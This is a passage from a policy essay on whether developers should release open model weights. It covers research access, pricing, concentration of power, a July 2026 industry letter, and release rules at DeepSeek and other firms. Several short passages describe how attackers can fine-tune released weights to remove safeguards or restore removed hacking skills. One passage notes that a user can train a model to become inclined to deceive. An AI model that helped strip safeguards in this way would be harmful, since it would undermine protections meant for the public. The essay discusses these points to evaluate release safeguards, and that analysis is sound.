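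A trial could separate the effect of help from the effect of a more capable model. Researchers might randomly assign forty clinics to four groups. The first would get an existing open model without help, the second the same model with help, the third a more capable model through hosted access without help, and the fourth that more capable model with help. After a year, they would compare the hours saved and the mistakes made. If the second group did nearly as well as the fourth, help with the existing model supplied most of the benefit. The difference between those two groups would also estimate, at least for clinics, *b* in the earlier sum, which is the benefit that a better model adds for people who already use existing models well.

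## What new releases do for research, competition and the spread of power

Releasing an open-weight model also affects people who never run it. Customers of closed models may pay less because a cheaper open one exists, and everyone benefits if researchers find a dangerous flaw by studying the open model's weights. The sixth premise is that withholding new models would sacrifice few of these benefits, or that people could get the same benefits in other ways. Older open models already provide some of them, so withholding a more capable model would sacrifice only the benefits it would add.

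### Which research needs the newest weights

Researchers can do some safety studies by typing questions into a hosted model, but others require examining or changing the model itself. Seger and colleagues sorted safety research by the access it needs. The first two columns below follow their account, and the third lists what an older open model can't provide.

| Kind of study | Access needed | What older weights can't provide |
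| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring what a model can do | Sending prompts and reading the answers | Results for the newest models |
| Alignment, or making a model follow people's preferences and values | Fine-tuning, and often details of the original training | Evidence that a method works on more capable models |
| Interpretability, or explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | Reading and changing the weights and internal signals | The workings of abilities that older models lack |
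| Emergent abilities, which appear only in the most capable models | Varies with the question | The abilities themselves |

Interpretability is the only research field that clearly requires full or nearly full access to the weights. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought even this field had little need for the largest models, because running its methods on them took too much computing power. That judgement may now be out of date.

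Some alignment studies require details of how a model was trained as well as its weights. Seger and colleagues cite a team that wanted to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions. The team left out two OpenAI models because it couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference between them. Publishing the weights would not have settled this unless OpenAI had also explained how it trained both models.

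Much of the safety research described earlier used no frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own small models to test data filtering, because they needed to control what the models read. More computing time would have helped them more than a new release. But if older models rarely recognise that someone is testing them, researchers can learn little from those models about whether models behave better when they recognise a test.

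In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. That is a strong reason to keep good open models available, but it doesn't show how new they have to be. New weights are also of little use to a university that can't run them.

### Supervised access, and who controls it

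Seger and colleagues argue that developers can provide many of the benefits of release without publishing the weights. A developer can let vetted researchers download a copy ("gated download"). It can also offer a research service that allows more fine-tuning and inspection than the commercial one, pay outsiders to attack the model before launch, or reward members of the public who report flaws. OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of flaws in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500, but few described problems its own testers had missed.

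Gated download gives researchers the most freedom and carries the most risk, as the leak of the first Llama model showed. A research service avoids that risk, but its users can do only the experiments the developer permits.

The developer also usually decides who gets access. Seger and colleagues expect companies with too many applicants to favour people they know and collaborators who support their commercial interests. They warn of "independence by permissions", where academics do good work on questions that the developer has in effect chosen. A researcher may not know what to ask for, because only the developer knows what is unusual about its model. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body should decide, and name the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, as a candidate. AISI now tests leading models itself, which is different from choosing which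 outside researchers may study them.

How many researchers supervised access excludes depends on how many could use the weights if they were published. Suppose 200 research groups want to study a new model, only 30 have the computers to run it, and the developer admits 20 of those 30. Publishing the weights would serve ten more groups. If a public programme then gave all 200 enough computing time, publishing would serve 180 more. Generous support for researchers therefore increases the number excluded when the newest weights are withheld, unless the developer also admits more people.

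Access can also end suddenly. In the summer of 2026, the White House flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disputed its severity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the dispute led to export controls that forced the company to take Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. Anyone halfway through an experiment on either model would have had to stop, whatever Anthropic had promised them. A contract could guarantee researchers a fixed version for two years, and a public computing centre could hold a copy in case the company withdrew the model, but neither would protect researchers from a government order. A government could also ban the use of downloaded weights, but it would have to find the copies to enforce the ban.

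Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, adds that a company that controls access to frontier models can come to see itself as the governor of the technology. He thinks many leaders of these companies are thoughtful and serious, but good intentions are "not a governance system". Supervised access can replace release for much planned, cooperative research, but it is a poor substitute for research the developer would rather nobody did, unless someone else decides who gets access.

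### Prices and dependence on one supplier

Many companies can host the same open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Sellers of closed models can then charge more only for what their models do better.

Suppose an open model processes an insurance claim for 10 cents, and a closed model makes fewer mistakes, which is worth another 30 cents to the insurer. The closed model's developer can charge at most 40 cents. If its next model raises that advantage to 90 cents and open models don't improve, the developer can charge up to $1. A new open model that halves the advantage would lower the limit to 55 cents. But if two companies sell equally good closed models, competition between them might keep the price at 20 cents even without a new open model. The loss from withholding a new open model therefore depends on how many closed developers remain and how hard they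 compete.

Older open models still hold down the price of work they can do well. They have less effect on the price of harder work, which is where a more capable release matters. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, though this doesn't show what closed models would cost if open ones did not exist.

Open weights also give customers a fallback if they lose their supplier. When Fable was offline for three weeks, a firm that relied on it could have switched to an open model, if it had prepared one. An older model would have been adequate, with some loss of quality. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, says companies such as Microsoft and Uber are rethinking their reliance on closed tools because of their cost, and urges firms to be "owners, not renters". A firm can own an older model just as securely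 as a new one. But as closed models improve, a three-year-old fallback may become too weak to take over the firm's work.

### Brooks and Seger on concentrated power

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss and, two days later, the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model. Later that month, Ben Brooks wrote in AI Frontiers that he saw companies converging on releasing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. He argued that if AI becomes essential to the economy, this practice will leave workers, small firms and public agencies renting their tools from a few companies, which he called "digital feudalism".

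Brooks gives three reasons why people need open models as capable as the closed ones. Auditors can look for hidden faults before anyone relies on a model. Specialists can adapt a model to their own field, and he counts more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Users can also keep their data from the developer by technical means, without having to trust a promise. Older open models provide the same benefits for the tasks they can do, so his argument for more capable ones depends on there being important tasks that only the best models can handle.

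He concedes that companies may not keep releasing the weights of frontier models. The models are so expensive that only companies with other profitable businesses may be willing to give them away, perhaps only for a time and under restrictive licences. He also accepts that governments might require outside testing and a documented decision before release.

Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, also worries about concentrated power but doubts that open weights do much to reduce it. She and her colleagues distinguish four meanings of democratising AI: widening who develops it, uses it, profits from it and governs it. Release helps most with development, because outsiders can modify the model. It also lets more people use AI and share in the profits. It does least for governance, because people who download a model still have no say in what the largest companies build next.

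Releasing a model can even strengthen the company that made it. Outsiders improve the model for free, the company puts their best ideas into its products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. The Living Library's *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* presents a paper by Widder, Whittaker and West, who argue that openness alone leaves power concentrated, because a few companies still control the data, labour and computing behind large models. Tech Policy Press' *Will open source AI shift power from big tech* takes the middle position that the effect on the market is more uncertain than either side admits.

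Seger and colleagues propose other ways to spread power over governance. Citizens' assemblies could advise on major decisions, a trust run by members of the public could hold a share that outvotes all the others, and governments could regulate the companies or tax and redistribute their profits. These measures would influence decisions that open weights don't affect. But someone has to adopt and maintain them, and a company or a later government can abolish a board or weaken a law. A published model can't be withdrawn, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also makes release a lasting limit on the developer's power.

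Open weights don't limit every kind of power, however. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The developer of a closed model can refuse such uses, though it risks being blacklisted, but a government using open weights doesn't need anyone's agreement. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Interconnects that the conflict would probably be "profoundly good for open weight AI" in the long run. That outcome might also give the military more freedom to act, which most people who want to spread power don't intend.

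### The letter of July 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) recounts that, six days later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Reports also spread that officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open models.

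Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the response, an open letter of 24 July titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The copy published by Microsoft lists about 270 signatories. They include chipmakers such as AMD and Intel, cloud companies such as Amazon and CoreWeave, and developers such as Meta and Mistral. Customers such as Uber and Siemens, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation also signed.

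The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted measures that leave ordinary distillation alone. The requests for computing and shared tools are a form of adoption support, since governments could grant them even if developers released no new weights.

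Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had declined. Amodei replied on the Monday on Anthropic's website. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main fears, he wrote, because the people he worries about are hostile governments and criminals. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He rejected the letter's claims that they necessarily help defenders and make safeguards easier to develop. He asked for three things instead:

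- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, while less capable ones from start-ups and universities should be exempt.

He added that the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

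Despite their quarrel, both sides opposed a general ban and wanted targeted action against improper distillation. They differed most clearly on testing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to find dangers before they cause harm. Neither side asked developers to stop publishing more capable models and support existing ones instead.

Both sides had money at stake. Artzi points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Amodei's first demand would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* explains that a few laboratories sell the model itself, while most of the signatories treat the model as a cost or as one part of what they sell, so they want models to be cheap. Foundation Capital invests in technology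 companies, so it has interests of its own.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its first two demands would hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei says protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. OpenAI also depends on closed models, so its signature is harder to explain by commercial interest. Artzi suspects that some signatories were following their public relations departments. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which are wrong.

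### Why companies give models away

If companies release models for their own reasons, they may stop releasing them regardless of safety concerns. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure those reasons. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. For each month, they counted how many developers on Hugging Face had built on each model. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, data, architecture, and ease of fine-tuning and use.

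Jamison and Yu model a company that chooses how open to be, after which outside developers choose what to build on. Openness benefits the company in the short term if more developers adopt its model and buy related services, and in the long term if it learns from their work and makes a better model next time. But the company also gives up revenue and helps its rivals. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits cover less than half of these costs, so companies must be releasing models mainly to improve later ones. A hundred more outside developers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

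The effect of openness on adoption shrank as models improved. If *q* is a model's quality, a small increase in openness changed the logarithm of the odds that a developer would build on it at a rate of

6.453 − 14.923*q*.

Replacing a restrictive licence with a fully open one would raise those odds by about 39% at the median quality (0.169), but lower them by about 16% at the highest quality in the data (0.575). Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models need so much computing power that most developers can't run them anyway. They also found that companies tended to be less open as their models approached the frontier.

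The "less than half" estimate is fragile. Jamison and Yu could not see the companies' costs, so they inferred the costs that would best explain the observed choices, assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 units of short-term benefit. They then estimated that value at 0.03, and when they tried to make the two figures agree, the calculation became unstable. Every model in the data also received full marks for publishing its weights, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones and offers little direct evidence on whether to release the weights at all.

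If the general pattern is right, the companies closest to the frontier have the weakest commercial reasons to release their weights. Meta's move from Llama to the closed Muse Spark fits this pattern. Some of the benefits lost by withholding might then disappear anyway, so it would be wrong to count them all in the cost *c* of withholding.

### Whether open releases slow the frontier

Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, argues that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". His argument, as *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) explains it, is that open models speed up adoption but weaken the incentive to pay for the next expensive training run. Willison (2026) quotes Ball as saying that companies have only a few months after a launch to recover their costs before rivals catch up and profits shrink. Ball was writing about government limits on access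 to new models, but a free rival also shortens that period.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $150 million a month until an equally good open model appears. If that takes eight months, the company brings in $1.2 billion and can pay for the next model. If it takes five, the company brings in $750 million and loses money.

Stout replies that if customers keep paying for the best models, free ones are little threat, and if they switch, the extra quality was not worth the price. But as the example shows, customers may value a model highly and still stop paying for it once they can get an equal one free, which is why many countries grant patents. His better reply is that companies can profit from what they build on free products, as they did when they built Android and much of the cloud industry on Linux. *Open-source communism* similarly objects that Ball applies ordinary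 economic intuitions to a field that has historically behaved differently.

The weak point in the comparison with Linux, as Artzi notes, is that programmers can donate their time to free software, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity needed to train a model. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, as American officials claim, closed companies are paying part of that cost.

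So far, investors don't seem discouraged. Axios reports that Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and that businesses kept paying its premium prices after the quarrel in July. But Kimi K3 had been out for only a few days by then, so this is weak evidence about what happens when open models come so close to the best closed ones.

Even if Ball is right, slower investment is a drawback only for people who want the frontier to advance quickly. In the same week as Amodei's post, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" that advance. For them, Ball's argument would be a reason to release weights. It would also mean that withholding weights, which many people support for safety reasons, could speed up development of the models they fear.

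### Two years without more capable weights

In a hypothetical scenario starting in January 2027, no developer releases weights more capable than those already public. Governments and companies pay generously for computing, maintenance and training, and developers may still publish smaller and cheaper models at the existing level of capability. Closed models keep improving. If the best open models start four to seven months behind the best closed ones, they will be 28 to 31 months behind at the end of 2028.

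| Who | What they keep | What they lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University researchers | Models they can take apart, and computers to run them | Independent study of abilities that appear during the two years |
| Offices with routine work, such as Ticino's translators | Nearly everything, at a falling price | Little |
| Firms with difficult work, such as complex software | A weaker fallback if a closed service stops | An open rival that limits the price of the best models |
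| Companies that host open models | Customers with routine work | Customers who move to better closed models |
| Projects that adapt other developers' models, such as SEA-LION | The base models of 2026 | Better base models, unless they train their own |
| Countries without a leading developer | Models that no foreign company can switch off | Any such model near the frontier |

Supervised access, if an independent body ran it, could give the researchers back much of what they lose. Competition among closed developers could protect many of the firms. The countries have no good substitute. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta could negotiate for hosted access to the best models, but the supplier or the supplier's government could end it. The export controls on Fable and Mythos show that this risk is real.

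The losses would also grow faster than the delay. After five months, a doctoral student could still publish work on last year's model, and a host would have lost few customers. After two years, some hosts might have shut down, and engineers who maintained the free software might have taken jobs at companies that don't release their models' weights. They would not all come back when releases resumed. So *c* in the earlier sum depends on how long the withholding lasts. The sixth premise is plausible for a delay of several months, but much harder to defend for a delay of several years.

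## Developers' rules for deciding whether to release weights

A developer can release some models, delay others and withhold only those that fail a test, which keeps more of the benefits of openness than withholding every new model for years. *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard for making this choice in 2025, so a model that one company considered too dangerous to release could resemble one that another company had already published. In December 2026 DeepSeek set out conditions for releasing its weights. How much such conditions reduce risk depends on their details, since a test that every model passes doesn't prevent any releases.

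### Four kinds of conditional release

Developers attach conditions to a release in four main ways, and often combine them.

| Form of release | What the developer does | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged | Offers hosted access first and publishes the weights later | Some dangers appear only once people can modify the model |
| Tiered | Sets stricter conditions for more capable models | The tests may put a dangerous model in too low a tier |
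| Smaller models only | Publishes compact models and keeps its flagship private | A new small model may be as capable as an old large one |
| Reduced capabilities | Removes a dangerous skill, then publishes the weights | Users may be able to train the skill back in |

Developers who stage a release give people access in a set order and normally make the weights public in the end, but under a tiered rule they may keep the weights private indefinitely.

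Hosting a model before releasing its weights is a real test only if the developer is prepared to change its plans. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and as an online service on 24 October 2026, and promised the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It had also allowed eleven days between launch and weights for Kimi K3 in July. A company that has announced a date can still call off the release, but it would disappoint customers and have to explain what it had found.

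Attackers can also wait for the weights to be released. Suppose ten groups want to use a new model for serious crime and know that the weights will be public in eleven days. They have little reason to test their methods on a service that the developer monitors, so eleven days without an incident is weak evidence about what they will do later. The developer may still discover faults that ordinary customers run into.

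### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic AI risks on 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the policy treats releasing weights and launching a hosted service as separate decisions, so approval for the website or API does not authorise DeepSeek to publish the weights.

1. DeepSeek tests the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer the model, change it or shut it down. If it wants to publish the weights, it runs these tests without the safeguards of its hosted service, because those safeguards don't come with the weights.
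2. It compares the results with those of reference models and gives the new model a level from L1 to L3. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek does this separately for each area and doesn't rely on an overall ranking.
3. It applies the conditions for that level, which the table below sets out.
4. From L2 upwards, a new ethics committee has to approve the release of the weights.
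5. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead. According to Inc. Russia, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's capabilities. It may still offer the model as a hosted service if the separate assessment allows that.

| Level | Capability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
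| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, reduces it, obtains the committee's approval and considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier, meaning the best models available through controlled channels | The committee approves, and DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

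The remaining risk is whatever is left after the company has taken measures to reduce it.

Testing without the service's safeguards is a sensible requirement, but it shows only how the model behaves for someone who downloads it and runs it unchanged. An attacker may also fine-tune the model. OpenAI did this in its tests of gpt-oss, but published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such test.

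Liu reports that DeepSeek also considers a model's inclinations, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted service, where the developer controls the model's training, but much less useful for open weights, because a user can train the inclination into a model that already has the ability. DeepSeek should therefore rely little on a model's good behaviour when deciding whether to publish its weights.

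### A model at L1 in biology and L3 in cyber

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that scores 52 out of 100 on its biology tests. The strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 75, so the new model is L1 in biology. On the cyber tests, the new model scores 64, the strongest open-weight model scores 40 and the best closed model scores 62, so the new model is L3 in cyber. It is L1 in the other two areas.

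Across biology and cyber, the new model's scores average 58, the strongest open scores average 50, and the best closed scores average 68.5. Averaging would therefore put the new model at L2, even though it is better at hacking than any other model. Classifying each area separately avoids this mistake.

DeepSeek can't release the model's biology capabilities without its hacking capabilities, because both are in the same weights. Whether it can release the weights therefore depends on the L3 conditions for cyber. The committee has to judge whether the remaining cyber risk is far enough below the red line, and DeepSeek has to record the reasons. If the margin is too small, the company can keep the weights private and apply to offer the model as a hosted service with filters and monitoring.

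DeepSeek can also try to make the model worse at hacking. If it cut the cyber score from 64 to 58, the model would drop to L2. DeepSeek would still need to analyse the risk and obtain approval, but it would no longer have to document a safety margin. The model would remain 18 points ahead of the strongest open model, so this large easing of the conditions might come with only a small reduction in what attackers could do.

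### What happens when the reference models improve

The levels depend on other companies' models as well as the one DeepSeek is testing. If DeepSeek withholds the model that scored 64 in cyber, and in June a competitor publishes the weights of one that scores 66, DeepSeek's model falls from L3 to L1 because it is now weaker than the strongest open model.

Withholding it would now prevent little additional harm, but a rule of this kind also lets small additions to risk accumulate.

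According to published accounts of the policy, the fall to L1 also means that DeepSeek doesn't have to compare the model's risk with its red lines, a check required only from L2 upwards. Suppose the cyber red line corresponds to a score of 60. The competitor's model has crossed it, and so has DeepSeek's at 64, but at L1 DeepSeek could release its model after an ordinary safety assessment, though that assessment might catch the problem. It would be safer to check every model against the red lines, whatever its level, and then decide openly whether the competitor's release justifies an exception.

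The upper boundary moves too. If closed developers raise the best cyber score from 62 to 75 over the same months, a new DeepSeek model that scores 74 will only be L2, although it is much better at hacking than the model that was L3 in January. A developer that always stays a few months behind the frontier would never have to document a safety margin. DeepSeek may usually be in this position, given how far behind the leading American models CAISI found V4 Pro to be, so L2 may matter much more than L3 for now.

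DeepSeek must also decide which closed models count toward the frontier. As a Chinese competitor, it may be unable to test a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If it used only models it could buy access to, the frontier would look lower and its own models would reach L3 sooner. This would make the rule stricter for reasons unrelated to danger.

### A company judging itself

DeepSeek decides whether it has met its own conditions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. If each team had one seat, the security team would have one vote in seven. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to, and the written justification for an L3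 release is internal.

The members may feel commercial pressure to release the weights or to withhold them. Inc. Russia describes the availability of DeepSeek's models as one of the company's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic, so a product manager has reason to want the weights published. But withholding them could make corporate customers more dependent on DeepSeek's hosted service, and a company might then describe a commercial decision as a safety measure.

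Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety and profit conflict, but reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

The policy bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage, according to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The choice of experts can therefore affect the result. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on biological misuse, one from the US National Academies and one from the research institute RAND. Both concluded that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, while RAND examined general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching experts' level. A committee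 that relied on the National Academies report might be content to keep monitoring the risk, while one that relied on RAND's might want to stop a release.

Nobody has found a way to make these decisions without judgement, but DeepSeek could make its judgement easier to check. Before testing a model, it could publish which results would count as crossing a red line and what margin it would consider sufficient. Outsiders can already partly check the levels by running similar tests on the reference models, but they have no comparable way to check a margin that exists only in an internal document.

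Even with these weaknesses, the policy commits DeepSeek to more than Chinese developers have usually offered. The same Bulgarian report cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies had published safety test results. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, and Exame reports that it has not announced the closure of any particular model. The committee's decision on the first model to reach L2 will show whether it is willing to refuse release.

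### What Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba did in late 2026

Three of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors changed their releases in the autumn of 2026, after China's government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed cyber-related material from the data and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

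The filtered version, K3.1 Pro, failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, at 19% compared with 9.5%. It was still better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already released to the public. The two failure rates don't show K3.1 Pro's marginal risk, because they compare it with a model that nobody outside Moonshot can use. Nobody had independently verified the results.

Moonshot's aim is also looser than DeepSeek's rule. It would rule out releasing the hypothetical model at a cyber score of 64, because the best closed model scores 62. It would allow its release at 58, even though the best open model scores only 40. DeepSeek's committee would have to review that release at L2, while Moonshot's stated aim adds no further condition.

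Tencent announced its Hy4 model on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report that the company trained it on defensive work such as finding and repairing software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Tencent's own security specialists then tested the model and found no sign that it gave users more help in breaking into software. The company also said that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

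Some of the excluded material would also have helped defenders, who pay specialists to test their networks by attacking them. Sunil and Baptista don't describe a test of how much hacking skill users could restore by fine-tuning.

Tencent also staged its release. It launched the model first and said it would publish the weights and safety documents in the coming days. Publishing them together lets users read about the risks before they install the model, but gives outside researchers no time to challenge the findings before the weights are public.

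Alibaba divided its models by size. Ding and Anderson report that it launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. In early December, TechNode reported in a headline that the company had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller model that accepts other inputs besides text and can process a million tokens at once. Anyone can see which weights are available, but outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba made the decision for safety or profit.

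A size limit is convenient because a developer knows a model's size before running any tests. *Beyond the Binary* calls size an imperfect measure that still gives some indication of capability, and notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. But developers keep making small models more capable. If a model with 35 billion parameters can do next year what a model ten times larger does today, a size limit will allow the release of the capability it was meant to hold back, so Alibaba would have to test the small model as well.

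### Three proposals for a common rule

Three groups of researchers have each proposed a set of rules that any developer could adopt. The oldest set is a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, produced in January 2025. The other two are *Beyond the Binary* and the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026.

| Rule or practice | Who decides | On what test | On failure |
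| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | The company, with its committee's approval from L2 | Four areas, without the service's safeguards, against reference models and red lines | Delay, a different or weaker version, or hosted access only |
| Moonshot | The company | Whether the weights would extend the cyber frontier | Not stated; it weakened K3.1 Pro in advance |
| Tencent | The company | Its own specialists' cyber and biology tests | Not stated |
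| Alibaba | The company | Not stated | The flagship's weights stay private |
| *Beyond the Binary* | The developer, using thresholds that safety institutes and specialists help to set | Tests against specific threats | Downloads for vetted researchers, or access without the weights |
| Berkeley profile | The developer | A period of controlled access without substantial harm | The weights stay private |
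| Tse and colleagues | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | Tampering tests and comparison with existing tools | Staged or restricted release, or suspension |

The Berkeley profile recommends a staged release. A developer that plans to publish weights should first offer controlled access to the model. It should publish the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period and it is confident it can manage the risks. The most capable models should get the longest and deepest evaluation. With the invented model, DeepSeek would run a hosted service and watch how customers used the model's hacking skills. This would reveal careless misuse but not the plans of attackers waiting for the weights. The profile also leaves the developer to decide how long a period is sufficient.

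*Beyond the Binary* would have people outside the company make part of the judgement. It recommends that government safety institutes develop risk thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. It suggests the institutes copy the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews how new chemistry could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. Developers could present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about a model's safety to the evidence for it.

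A developer could still give some users access to a model that failed its test for open release. Security researchers with suitable credentials could download the hypothetical model, and others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated system that lets them use the model without obtaining its weights. *Beyond the Binary* compares this arrangement with UK Biobank and the American database dbGaP, which give sensitive medical data only to approved researchers. Providing the downloads and the sandbox costs money, and downloaded copies can leak.

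The paper acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It also cannot make institutes agree, and their priorities differ. It notes that Singapore's institute has concentrated on particular applications and Britain's on the most capable models.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model can have a full release only if the risk is acceptable for modified versions as well as the original. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release. A red model gets no release until the developer has evaluated it again. To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend judging these four factors together instead of setting a separate pass mark for each.

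Developers should simulate the whole range of changes that a user could make to a model, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and merging with another model. This requirement is more demanding than DeepSeek's policy about modified models. Developers should test what skilled attackers can do even if most users are unskilled. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for anyone to run.

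If these tests showed that a well-equipped attacker could restore the six points DeepSeek had cut from the invented model's cyber score, the developer would have to judge the model at 64 rather than 58. Capabilities that users can easily recover would not count as reduced. Tse and colleagues would also require new tests whenever the developer changed the training data, the tools the model can use or the way it is released.

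The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with closed ones. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on weak models, but the standard again shifts as closed models improve. The red lines limit this problem, because a model that crosses one is suspended even if closed models are far ahead.

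The framework leaves one of DeepSeek's four areas, loss of control, off its list of risks that open weights make worse, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights adds to that danger. DeepSeek tests for it before every release. The burden of testing is small compared with the harm that a mistake could cause, so DeepSeek's approach seems wiser while the evidence remains limited.

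Z.AI helped to write a framework that would govern its own models, which is a reason for caution. In its favour, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, roughly as the framework recommends. But the framework sets no numerical threshold that would have required Z.AI to stop the release. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model depending on how much risk they will tolerate, so with five developers at the frontier, the one most tolerant of risk would still decide what the public gets.

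### Support for users when weights stay private

Only *Beyond the Binary* connects caution about new models with help for people who use the old ones. It suggests that developers who believe in openness can promote the adoption of existing open-weight models and help communities use them responsibly, rather than release ever more powerful models "simply in pursuit of an open-access ideal". This is close to the second course, but the paper gives it only two sentences and recommends nothing specific. It says developers "can" offer this support, which leaves it optional, and withholding a model doesn't oblige them to offer more.

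The other rules deal with the model under review. Tse and colleagues list wider adoption as a benefit of openness and recommend that developers publish filter models and good documentation, both of which help people who install a released model. They don't say what a developer owes users when it suspends a release. Published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no support for users from whom it withholds access, and the Berkeley profile's advice on staged release concerns the risks of the new model.

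A developer's rule could link the decision to withhold new weights with support for models already released. Suppose DeepSeek withholds the weights of an L3 model and earns an extra $30 million a year from companies that would otherwise have run it themselves. It could promise to spend that money on security repairs for its older open models, cheap hosted access for clinics and schools, and computing time for researchers. DeepSeek would then gain nothing from withholding the weights, and outsiders would have less reason to suspect that it had invented a danger to attract customers.

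The promised sum would have to be reasonable. If the promise cost $40 million, the company would lose $10 million by withholding the weights and might be tempted to classify a dangerous model as safe. Nobody can measure the extra income from withholding precisely, because customers don't reveal what they would have done with the weights.

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by promising that, whenever it withholds a model's weights, it will maintain its best existing open model for two years, fixing security flaws and publishing corrected versions. Outsiders could easily check whether it had kept the promise. A hospital that used the older model to write letters or translate would know how long the model would be maintained, and maintenance would cost the developer far less than training the new model did.

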